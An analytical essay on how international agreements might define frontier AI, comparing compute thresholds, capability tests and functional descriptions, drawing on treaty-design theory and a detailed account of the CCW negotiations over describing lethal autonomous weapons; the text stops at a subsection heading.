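# Defining frontier AI for international agreements after the autonomous weapons definitional impasse

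## What a treaty definition of frontier AI has to do

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the large models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can write, program and work through problems in many fields. Researchers and some governments have proposed international agreements on these models, ranging from requiring states to tell each other about large projects to banning some models outright. Drafters have to separate the few models they want to cover from spam filters, translation tools and the many small models they don't, and they have no agreed way to do this. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on relative capability, on capability combined with danger, and on the amount of computation used in training. It also includes the sceptical view that the term is hype.

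### What the definition settles

Suppose a treaty requires states to report every frontier AI model to an international office before a company on their territory starts training it, and defines a frontier model as one whose training uses more than a set amount of computation. Each government then knows which companies to watch, because few can afford training runs that large. The duty to report starts when a company plans such a run. Inspectors know to check chips, electricity use and data centre logs, and a breach is an unreported run above the set amount.

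The treaty could instead define a frontier model as one that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Nobody can apply that definition with confidence until the model exists, so a duty to report beforehand makes little sense. Inspectors need access to the model itself, and whether a state has broken its promise depends on a test whose result two governments may read differently. Changing the definition changes whom the promise binds, when it starts, what outsiders can check and what counts as a breach, even if the wording of the promise stays the same.

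A treaty duty's trigger is the fact that makes the duty apply. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper on how lawmakers might draft such a trigger in domestic law, describes how an unclear one leads some companies to do more than the law requires, out of caution, and others to do less without meaning to and face punishment. Unlike companies, states often have no court to ask what the text means, and a state that suspects a rival of cheating has little to point to except that text.

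### Training compute and FLOP

An AI model is a huge collection of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model does well at some task, which for a language model is at first predicting the next piece of a text. Developers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total for the whole process. The most common figures in AI rules are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, a one followed by 25 or 26 zeros.

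FLOP and FLOPS are easily confused. As *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains, FLOP is a number of calculations, while FLOPS, which is clearer as FLOP/s, is the speed of the hardware. The same paper mentions a capacity of 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster of chips. If it never idled, a cluster of that speed would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, and 10²⁶ in about eleven and a half days. States could limit the speed of clusters or the total for each model, but limiting speed would not cap the total, since a slow cluster can reach any total if it runs long enough.

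Developers spend compute on both pretraining and post-training. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, comes first and has traditionally used the most compute. The main method of post-training is reinforcement learning, which Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes as teaching a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Anyone who drafts a limit on training compute has to specify whether post-training counts towards it.

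Running a finished model, called inference, also takes compute, and the amount affects what the model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a practice network for simulated cyberattacks, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to get through. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, no model it tested could finish the exercise until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A count of training compute includes none of the compute used in such a run. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compared the existing compute rules, found that all of them attach duties to training and none to inference.

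### Three kinds of definition

A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies to a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds in general as simple decision rules that compare a quantity with a fixed value and put whatever exceeds that value under closer scrutiny. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (summarised in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026).

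Compute is easy to measure, but it is only a proxy for the risk the rule is meant to address. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that it is a proxy for a proxy, because compute stands in for capability and capability stands in for risk. Each step introduces errors. A company might use 10²⁶ FLOP with poor methods and produce a mediocre model that the rule covers anyway, which makes the rule over-inclusive. The rule is under-inclusive if it misses a dangerous model, as it might when a company with better methods needs only a tenth of the compute. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute (known as algorithmic progress), so a threshold that nobody updates tends to become under-inclusive over time.

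A capability test skips one of the two steps. Evaluators measure what a model can do, for instance whether it can find exploitable flaws in software, and the rule applies if the score is high enough. The largest developers already apply similar tests to their own models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written safety framework in which they promise stronger security and tighter controls on release once a model reaches a stated level of capability. The attraction of a capability test is that it still works if somebody builds a dangerous model cheaply. But evaluators can't run it until the model exists, and the AISI exercise suggests that the same model can pass or fail depending on how much the testers spend.

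The remaining option is a functional description, which defines frontier AI in words, without a number. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, use one. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* paraphrases it as covering highly capable general-purpose AI that can handle "a wide variety of tasks" and at least matches the most advanced models. This definition is hard to object to, but it is also hard to apply without settling how many tasks make a wide variety and who decides whether one model matches another. Drafters often combine kinds of definition. For example, a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, paired a description of dangerous abilities with a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

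Which kind of measure fits depends partly on the duty. Bommasani and colleagues consider when each measure first becomes known. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, because it has to budget for it, whereas test results arrive after training and effects on the public after release. A duty to report a planned run therefore needs a figure available in advance, and compute is the natural choice. A crude trigger is acceptable for a duty to test, since including a harmless model wastes only some testing. Bommasani and colleagues would give compute roughly that role, as an easy first filter for models that may deserve a closer look.

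Defining frontier AI is harder when the treaty imposes a duty to refrain. A ban with a crude trigger will forbid harmless work or allow dangerous work, so governments are likely to fight over the trigger. A test of the finished model would come too late for a ban on building it, but there is time for one if the treaty bans only its release.

### Why the frontier moves

Most definitions of frontier AI are relative. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. Under either definition, the list of frontier models changes every few months without anyone amending the text. A model drops off when better ones appear,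 even though it is no less dangerous.

How far a model can trail the best and still count as frontier affects which models a treaty covers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) matched the cyberattack skill scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Such a model would probably pass a test of being within a year of the best, but it would fail a strict reading of the Seoul wording, which requires a match with the most advanced.

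A fixed number has the opposite problem, because it stays the same while the field advances. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier systems has historically doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the world's largest training run would be a sixteenth of the largest run two years later. Progress is also too uneven to plan around. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of general capability began to rise almost twice as fast from April 2024. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that a measure of how well OpenAI's models predict a fixed body of text after pretraining has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. That result covers one company's models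 on one dataset, and it measures prediction rather than danger. Still, negotiators who had picked a number in 2025 and allowed for steady progress could only have guessed at a change of that size.

### The autonomous weapons talks and the question of order

States have recently had a long argument of this sort about autonomous weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with more than 120 parties that bans or restricts particular weapons. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) describes it as a framework convention, in which the main text contains general provisions and five protocols contain the rules on particular weapons, including blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Any party may propose a further protocol. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016 to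 discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The group's latest mandate, reproduced in the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025), was to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature".

Consensus in this setting means that no state formally objects. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, distinguish it from unanimity, since a government can let a text pass while disagreeing with parts of it and recording its reservations. They also report the complaint that the rule has become a veto. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) makes that complaint directly, arguing that a single country can block a proposal under the CCW's procedure. The GGE adopted a report containing a description of LAWS by consensus on 4 September 2026, according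 to its chair's statement in the United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In November the parties nevertheless failed to open treaty negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia, as does Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), which openly favours a treaty.

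Anyone who wants an agreement on frontier AI therefore has to decide whether the parties should settle a precise trigger before signing, so that they know exactly which models they mean, or sign vaguer words now and sharpen them later. They could sharpen the wording through protocols or through an update mechanism, which is a procedure for changing the definition without renegotiating the whole treaty. Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for wording left vague on purpose so that governments who disagree can all accept it. Such wording can get a treaty signed, but it can also leave the parties with nothing they are able to enforce.

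Four criteria help in comparing the options. Accuracy is how well a trigger captures the models the parties are worried about and excludes the rest.

A definition is verifiable if one state can check another's compliance without taking its word for it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* calls training compute a measure that people can readily monitor and verify, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that no jurisdiction it examined has an independent technical means of confirming them. Both can be right, because a company can easily count its own operations, but that does not help a foreign inspector if the company won't cooperate. Self-assessment has a poor record even in domestic regulation. Bommasani and colleagues cite a New York AI rule under which companies decided for themselves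 whether they were in scope, and noncompliance was widespread.

Durability is how long a definition keeps working as the technology changes. US export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that commercial machines soon passed the threshold and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually, the paper says, the unit of measurement itself became obsolete, which left the controls "ineffective at best" for several years.

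Finally, a definition has to be acceptable to states. The drafters of an AI agreement need not copy the CCW's consensus rule, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. Even a threshold that is accurate, easy to check and durable would achieve little if the United States or China, where the leading developers work, refused to sign. Both governments will consider how the definition affects their own companies.

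## What theory says about precise and deliberately vague treaty terms

Lawyers and political scientists debated precise and vague rules long before anyone had to define frontier AI. Much of the resulting theory concerns who interprets a text after the parties have signed it, and the consequences of disagreements over its meaning.

### Precision and who interprets the text

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes how law-like an international arrangement is along three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds states. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines what they must, may or may not do, and delegation is how much authority they have given a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply it. Each can vary independently. For instance, the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding but mostly general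 in its wording, and the Montreal Protocol added precise rules two years later. The article illustrates its framework with examples but does not test which design works best, and it does not claim that more law-like arrangements are better.

Its most useful point for drafters is that the effect of a vague term depends on who has the authority to interpret it. American antitrust law forbids "conspiracies in restraint of trade", and the phrase works because courts have spent a century giving it content. The founders of the European Economic Community banned price-fixing explicitly, added a general ban on agreements that distort competition, and left the European Court to apply the general ban to conduct they couldn't foresee. Where a treaty has no such court, as Abbott and colleagues point out, the states that a vague norm is supposed to restrain usually interpret it themselves, and no legislature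 can overturn a self-serving reading. A treaty on "highly capable" AI would therefore work very differently if an international agency decided which models counted than if the United States and China each decided for their own companies.

A government that distrusts the agency has a reason to insist on precision. At the 1998 conference that set up the International Criminal Court, the United States asked for exact definitions of every crime to avoid a broad delegation of authority. But a precise rule can still be lax. Abbott and colleagues note that drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour might slow down if told to "drive slowly", but not if told to keep below 55. Similarly, a compute threshold set far above what companies plan to use in training would be precise but restrain nobody.

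### What rules and standards cost

Legal writers call a precise command, such as a speed limit, a rule, and a general one, such as a ban on reckless driving, a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses the choice between them in economic terms. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court or official decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more work to create, because lawmakers have to settle the answers in advance. Standards take more work to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later. Rules should therefore do better when many similar cases arise, because that work is done once instead of being repeated in each case. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires.

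Kaplow also separates this question from how simple or complex a law is. The distinction matters for the complaint that thresholds are crude, because drafters could add exemptions or a second condition to a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and still settle everything in advance. Negotiating the more accurate limit would take longer.

The analysis is theoretical and assumes an adjudicator, which many treaties lack. Drafting also takes more effort between states, because negotiators have to bargain over the number as well as work it out. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) argues that states often prefer agreements with less precision, weaker obligations or less delegation, and the need to bargain may be part of the reason.

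### Flexibility when the future is uncertain

On Koremenos's (2016) account in *The Continent of International Law*, vague wording can be a sensible choice by governments that intend to cooperate. Koremenos disputes the suspicion sceptics may have that states write vague treaties when they don't mean to keep them. Using a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, Koremenos explains imprecision by the number of states involved and the problems they are trying to solve together, such as incentives to cheat, uncertainty, or disagreement over how to divide the gains. Once the analysis includes those factors, whether a treaty concerns human rights explains little or nothing about how imprecise it is.

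The legal scholar Laurence Helfer compares flexible treaty provisions to insurance, because a state is more willing to join if it can adjust or leave when the deal turns out badly. Vague terms can provide this flexibility, but so can an expiry date, which Koremenos studied in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*. States used expiry dates more when uncertainty was greater and when they were more averse to risk, and less when such dates were burdensome. A treaty on frontier AI could therefore set an exact compute threshold that lapses after two years. Rapid technical change is a good argument against a permanent threshold, but it is not by itself an argument for vague terms.

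In *Convergent Flexibility*, Canfil (2020) distinguishes vague terms, which have unclear boundaries, from general terms, which cover a broad category. If a park had banned "horse-drawn carriages" in 1885, the rule would not have kept out motor cars a year later, but a ban on "vehicles" would have. "Any AI model, however built" is a general term, while "highly capable" is a vague one.

Canfil tested the idea on 450 law students and lawyers, recruited through American law schools for a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes. Each advised a client on whether an invented treaty restricted a new satellite. The treaty used either specific or more general wording, the satellite had either an ordinary orbit or one the treaty's drafters had not foreseen, and the client was either a neutral registry or the government that had built the satellite. Participants with the specific text readily applied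 it to the ordinary satellite but were reluctant to apply it to the novel one, an effect of almost five points on a seven-point scale. Those with the general text tended to apply it to both. Working for the government did not significantly change which way participants advised.

This is good evidence that specific wording fails when technology changes in an unexpected direction. It is weaker evidence about vagueness, because the less specific text mixed broad and vague terms, and no group saw a text that was only vague. The participants were giving advice, which a determined government can ignore. Canfil finds a similar pattern in the history of two chemical weapons treaties.

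### The case for constructive ambiguity

Papić, in *In Defense of Uncertainty*, argues that indeterminate rules are inevitable in international law because states' interests differ so much. Byers (2004), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, bases a more specific argument on Security Council Resolution 1441, which the Council adopted unanimously in November 2002. The resolution declared Iraq in "material breach" of its disarmament duties and warned of "serious consequences", but it left out "all necessary means", the phrase that traditionally signals permission to use force. When the United States and Britain invaded Iraq four months later, they said the Council had authorised it, which France and Russia denied.

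Byers finds the legal arguments on both sides plausible and concludes that the Council's members knew this when they voted. Negotiators had worked on the five-page text for eight weeks, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the ambiguity. Byers also cites press reports that France's ambassador later urged American officials not to seek a second resolution, because a failed attempt would remove any doubt that the war was illegal.

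The ambiguity gave each government something it wanted. Britain could show voters a legal case for war. Opponents of the war got a delay and the return of weapons inspectors to Iraq. They also avoided pushing Washington into claiming a broad new right of pre-emptive attack, which Byers thinks could have done lasting harm to the existing rules on the use of force. In Byers's view, the only alternative to an ambiguous resolution that November was no resolution.

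Byers had to infer some of the motives his argument depends on, and the delay was short. Resolution 1441 dealt with one crisis, whereas a treaty on frontier AI would have to apply to successive models for years. Byers describes intentional ambiguity as a safety valve that gains time, but warns that a more ambiguous rule gives powerful states more scope to decide how it applies. In an AI treaty, the states with the most scope would probably be those whose companies build the models.

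### When ambiguity stores up disputes

*The Role of Creative Language in Addressing Political Asymmetries*, by Fischhendler, Wolf and Eckstein, describes how Israel and Jordan settled a water dispute by leaving parts of their 1994 peace treaty vague. Jordan wanted Israel to recognise its water rights, while Israel wanted only to divide the water by quantity. They agreed on the phrase "rightful allocation", which sounded like rights to Jordanians but in practice meant the amounts specified in the treaty. Some of Jordan's water would come from the Sea of Galilee, which Jordan regarded as shared and Israel did not. The treaty therefore said this water came from the "Jordan River" and deliberately left that term undefined.

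Fischhendler (2008), in *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution*, found that the parties used ambiguous wording because they were unequal in power, uncertain about the future and wary of giving up sovereignty. Some phrases let each government describe the treaty differently at home. Others left room to change the allocation in a crisis without renegotiating.

A companion study, *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive* (Fischhendler, 2008), examined how the two states carried out the treaty. It found that when politics and water supplies were unstable, clarifying a phrase stopped being a technical matter between two neighbours and became part of wider quarrels. Clarification became much harder, and the difficulty increased unevenly. A disagreement could stay minor for some time, then pass a threshold and quickly become a conflict.

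Yet the treaty has lasted. The Week's *Hydro politics of the Jordan River* (2026), an opinion piece, still presents it as a model of durable cooperation. The Program on Negotiation's *Water Diplomacy* credits joint monitoring and fact-finding, overseen by a committee with three members from each side. Neither source shows that the treaty would have failed without the committee. The explanation does fit what Abbott and colleagues say about delegation, although this committee could only coordinate and had none of a court's powers. It also helped that the treaty was vague mainly about principles and gave figures for the water itself, including 50 million cubic metres a year from Israel. States could likewise disagree about why advanced AI models are dangerous while agreeing on the exact size of training run they must report.

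Vague terms can also come to mean different things in different countries as governments write them into national law. Park and Konken (2022), in *Exploiting Treaty Ambiguity*, studied public health exceptions in the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. They argue that democratic governments, which face steady domestic pressure, are more likely to write definite circumstances into their own legislation where the treaty is ambiguous. If several governments did this with "frontier AI", they could end up with precise definitions that differ from one another.

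### A worked example

Suppose two states sign a five-year treaty that requires them to report frontier models. The figures here are invented and combine both states' costs.

A numeric trigger costs 50 units to negotiate. It misclassifies 5% of models in the first year, and each mistake costs 10 units. Nobody updates the number, so the error rate rises by 5 percentage points a year if technology changes slowly and by 20 if it changes fast. Over five years, the error rate averages 15% in the slow case and 45% in the fast one.

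A vague clause takes only 10 units to negotiate. Lawyers then spend 1 unit on each model working out whether the clause covers it. For one model in ten, the two states reach different answers, and one accuses the other of a breach.

If N is the number of models, spread evenly over the five years, m the average error rate and D the cost of a disputed breach, the totals are:

Numeric trigger: 50 + 10 × m × N

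Vague clause: 10 + (1 + 0.1 × D) × N

| Models (N) | Technical change | Cost of a dispute (D) | Numeric trigger | Vague clause | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Slow | 40 | 57.5 | 35 | Vague clause |
| 50 | Slow | 40 | 125 | 260 | Numeric trigger |
| 50 | Fast | 40 | 275 | 260 | Vague clause |
| 50 | Fast | 100 | 275 | 560 | Numeric trigger |
| 50 | Slow | 5 | 125 | 85 | Vague clause |

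If change is slow and each dispute costs 40 units, the numeric trigger has the lower total cost from the twelfth model onwards. If change is fast, it takes more than 80 models to reach that point. But if the states could reset the number each year, at 10 units per reset, and so hold errors at 5%, the numeric trigger in the third row would cost 115 units instead of 275, making it easily the less costly choice.

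The table assumes that the states can agree on a number. Suppose they can't, and that having no treaty would cost them 300 when there are fifty models. If a dispute costs 40, they should sign the vague clause, because its total cost is 260, which is less than 300. This is a simple version of Byers's argument. If a dispute costs 100, they would do better with no treaty. Fischhendler's finding complicates the choice, because it suggests that the cost of a dispute can jump from 40 to 100 after the states have signed.

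### Four predictions

If disagreement over wording keeps states from negotiating, a looser description that all can accept should get talks started. If they accept it and still refuse to negotiate, they probably disagree about the obligations.

Precise definitions should fail mainly when someone builds something the drafters did not foresee, sometimes to evade the definition. Definitions that name a broad category should last longer than narrow lists, as should definitions based on numbers that the parties can easily change.

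Vague terms should acquire a settled meaning where a standing body interprets them and competing national interpretations where none does. This will be hard to judge from the record because states often save flexible language for their most controversial provisions (Linos and Pegram 2016, *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*). A vague clause that works badly might have worked badly however it was worded.

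States should use numbers for duties that apply to many cases or where a false accusation would be dangerous, and vaguer words for statements of aims and for duties that seldom apply.

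## How states argued over and finally worded a description of autonomous weapons

Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2014 and moved from informal meetings to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2017 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). They had no common definition, and governments and organisations wrote their own. Some of these definitions covered weapons that had existed for decades, while others covered only weapons that nobody had yet built.

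### Rival definitions

According to *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an Air University survey of definitions put forward by states, the most common one comes from the US Department of Defense. The department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. Engaging a target means using force against it. The directive classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen. The American definition therefore depends on who selects the target, regardless of how intelligent the machine is.

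British military doctrine used a much narrower definition, reserving "autonomous" for systems that could understand what a commander wanted to achieve (their "higher-level intent") and work out their own way of achieving it. It classed less capable systems as automated. No weapon met this definition, so Britain could truthfully say that it had no autonomous weapons. In 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that the definition differed from those of most other governments and asked ministers to change it.

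China's definition was narrower still. Its 2018 paper for the GGE listed five basic characteristics of LAWS: the weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, attacks regardless of conditions and targets, and learns from its surroundings until its abilities exceed what people expected. Few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop or aim, so a ban based on this definition would restrict armed forces very little.

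The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, looked instead at a weapon's "critical functions", by which it meant selecting and attacking targets. The ICRC considers any weapon that does both without human intervention autonomous, however old or simple it is. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) reports on a meeting of 20 states and 14 individual experts about growing autonomy in these functions.

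Israel's Harpy shows how much the choice matters. It is a loitering munition, a small flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target. The Harpy detects signals from air-defence radars and dives at the source. Its crew decide where to send it and what kind of signal it should look for, but not which radar it hits.

| Definition | Is a Harpy hunting for radars covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
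| US directive | Yes | The munition picks the radar |
| British doctrine | No | It follows a signal and has no grasp of a commander's aims |
| China, 2018 | No | It attacks only radars and doesn't learn |
| ICRC | Yes | It selects and attacks without a person |

If the crew had instead assigned it one radar that they had already located, it would count as semi-autonomous under the American directive.

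The American and ICRC definitions also cover the automatic guns that warships have long used to shoot down incoming missiles. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains that such defences cause less concern because they operate near users who know the surroundings and can switch them off, and because they look for simple targets such as projectiles in the sky. Newer weapons recognise more complex targets, move around and work together in swarms. Both groups "select and engage" targets, so a definition based on that phrase is too broad if the aim is to regulate only the newer weapons.

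The political scientist Michael Horowitz pointed out in 2016 that people also apply the term at different levels, to a single munition, to the vehicle that carries it, or to a system that plans whole operations. In 2022 Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard compared the official definitions of states and international organisations and identified four aspects a definition needs to address: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and the purpose of use. They argued that because each definition stressed different aspects, governments were approaching the ethical and legal problems differently, which made agreement on regulation harder. Under the definitions in the table, for example, a British official and an American one could both have promised in 2018 to ban autonomous weapons and meant quite different weapons.

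### The rolling text

In 2024 the GGE's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gave governments a single draft to work on and revised it as they commented. They called it the rolling text. According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair later told the parties that the text had helped delegations move from political positioning to legal, military and technical questions.

By November 2024, states had provisionally agreed that LAWS could be described as "an integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" that enables the system to "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. Identifying a target means recognising an object as the kind of thing the weapon is meant to attack, and selecting it means choosing that object for attack. Because of the "or", a weapon qualified if it could do either, as long as it could also engage the target.

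The word "identify" was then dropped, and the Chair restored it in December 2025 without the "or", so a weapon now had to perform all three functions. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some observers at the talks thought this would narrow the description. Presumably they worried that if a crew loaded a munition with the features of a certain type of tank, a government could argue that the crew had done the identifying and the munition was only looking for a match. The Chair tried to block this argument by adding a sub-paragraph saying that a weapon still counts even if a person has set the parameters of its targets. These observers doubted that it was enough.

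The same revision dealt with two other disputed words, "lethal" and "integrated". The Chair removed some text defining "lethal" but kept a sub-paragraph under which LAWS still count as LAWS when used only to injure people or destroy objects. The Chair also changed "integrated" to "functionally integrated". Mexico later explained that this phrase was attractive because the parts of a system did not have to be in one physical unit. A radar on one hill and a launcher on another could together make up an autonomous weapon.

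The result was the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December. Its opening section describes LAWS as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A final sub-paragraph allows governments to change the description later and exclude some kinds of weapon. By August 2026 the draft also allowed them to add further types. Governments had accepted all this only on condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any of them could still reopen any phrase.

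The June 2026 version added a sentence that excluded a weapon when the people behind an attack had determined the specific target or group of targets. Norway had already regarded the removal of the word "or" as a big concession, and it called the June version a marked step back from the previous one.

### The last week

The GGE's mandate ended with a session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial, machine-made transcript, shows that governments still disagreed widely on the first morning. Brazil, speaking for 39 parties including itself, and the ICRC considered the June text good enough to start negotiations, while the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel wanted changes. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had already described the draft's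 characterization as "workable and principled" and asked governments not to narrow it.

The Chair said that every added word could cause a dispute, and asked delegates only whether they could live with the text. On 3 September, according to another United Nations transcript, the Chair scheduled a first reading of the revised report but held back five paragraphs. Paragraph 25, which describes LAWS, was held back because its wording might still change, and the other four were to go to informal talks that evening. On the Friday evening the Chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run late but keep its official end date. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister announced the next day that 128 countries had agreed.

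### Paragraph 25, phrase by phrase

The main sentence of paragraph 25 begins by describing LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". "Operating together" replaced "functionally integrated", which the United States objected to. American diplomats wanted to make clear that the system as a whole had to identify, select and engage targets, and that a single component performing part of this process would not qualify. Israel feared that "functionally integrated" would include outside sources that only supply information to a weapon, and suggested "integral" components instead. Russia wanted to ensure that the description covered systems whose parts are in separate units.

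According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair proposed "operate together" that afternoon, saying that it "ultimately conveys the same meaning" while avoiding a term that delegations understood differently. Russia accepted the new wording, and Britain preferred it.

The legal scholar Aurel Sari disputes that the meaning is the same. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari's October 2026 post on the blog EJIL: Talk!, argues that functional integration implied a component the weapon needed in order to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station would have fallen outside the old wording. Components can operate together much more loosely than that. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a possible target, software may process the data, another sensor may confirm the target and a launcher elsewhere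 may fire. The next attack may use different sensors and a different launcher. On Sari's reading, it may therefore be impossible to say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon.

Sari's reading fits the wording better, because nothing in "operating together" requires a component to be necessary. The Chair's explanation gives governments a reason to read the phrase narrowly, and Australia said it did not understand the text as intended to capture systems that only provide information to LAWS. But the boundary is hard to draw. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* gives the example of a computer vision system that points out objects to its human operator but cannot respond to them itself. That system is plainly not an autonomous weapon, but it may become part of one if an engineer connects its output to a launcher that fires without waiting for a person.

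#### Capability or purpose

The combination must be one "that is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". On the last day, the Chair read out several understandings for the record, which appear in a United Nations transcript. One was that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them. A system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter. The Chair added that the group had considered proposals worded in those terms but had not adopted them.

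China had proposed the most restrictive wording, limiting LAWS to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its delegate gave the example of a device for marking targets or lighting up a battlefield, which might kill someone in extreme circumstances and would then count as a lethal weapon. India and Israel preferred "designed to", which Israel defended as standard language in weapons treaties. India did not insist on it but warned against adding "primarily", because that word had led to differing views and litigation over the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons.

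Norway replied that design intent is hard to prove. It said that most weapons are built to produce a physical effect that people can use for various purposes, and that few are built specifically to kill human beings. The Chair recalled the German 88-millimetre gun of the Second World War, an anti-aircraft weapon that proved extremely effective against tanks. Switzerland objected that a design test would shift attention from what a system can do to what its makers say it is for.

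The Swiss objection seems to me the strongest of these for a treaty, because a state can always describe its own intentions favourably.

A frontier AI developer could likewise claim that it never designed a model for cyberattacks, but outsiders with access could test whether the model can carry them out.

Wording based on capability is broad, though. Sari argues that, read literally, the description might cover a single sensor in a network because the sensor is capable of contributing to an attack. States might then have to treat the sensor as part of a weapon and review its legality under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which requires such reviews for new weapons. Sari is unsure whether governments intended this. The grammar gives some reason to doubt that they did, since the combination as a whole has to be capable, and a lone sensor cannot engage anything.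 But this distinction helps little if nobody can tell beforehand which sensors belong to the combination.

India wanted a paragraph to protect research on the components of autonomous weapons. It noted that many of these components are not weapons in themselves and have more peaceful uses than military ones. According to Air University's survey, companies and universities do most of the development, for products such as self-driving cars.

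South Africa wanted the text to require that a weapon "positively identify" its target. Norway sympathised but warned that this could limit the definition of LAWS to weapons that identify targets reliably, leaving the rules without coverage of unreliable ones, which are more worrying. The final wording leaves out "positively". Drafters of capability tests for AI could make the same mistake if they required a model to do something dangerous well, which would exempt a model that did it erratically.

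#### Loss of life

The weapon must be able to engage the target "in a way that results in loss of life". Russia, India, Israel and the United States had pressed for a reference to lethality in the main sentence. Russia pointed out that the GGE's mandate concerned lethal weapons and proposed "causing death to a person". Austria answered that lethality is not a category in the laws of war. Panama asked whether an autonomous weapon that took off a civilian's limb without killing anyone would fall outside the text.

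On the first afternoon the Chair inserted "with lethal force" and admitted that the group needed the words to reach consensus. Panama and Russia both asked what they meant. Russia suggested referring to lethal consequences, and the final phrase is closer to that suggestion than to the Chair's. Norway had already identified a problem with referring to results, which is that people would learn whether a weapon was covered only after firing it. The Chair's understanding about "is capable of" removes this problem, because a weapon has to be able to kill but need not kill anyone on a given occasion.

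Sub-paragraph (b) reinforces this by keeping a system within the description when its use causes only injury or damage. The Chair recorded that sub-paragraph (b) and the main sentence form a single package. The weapon in Panama's example would therefore still count, provided it could have killed.

#### How much human involvement takes a weapon out

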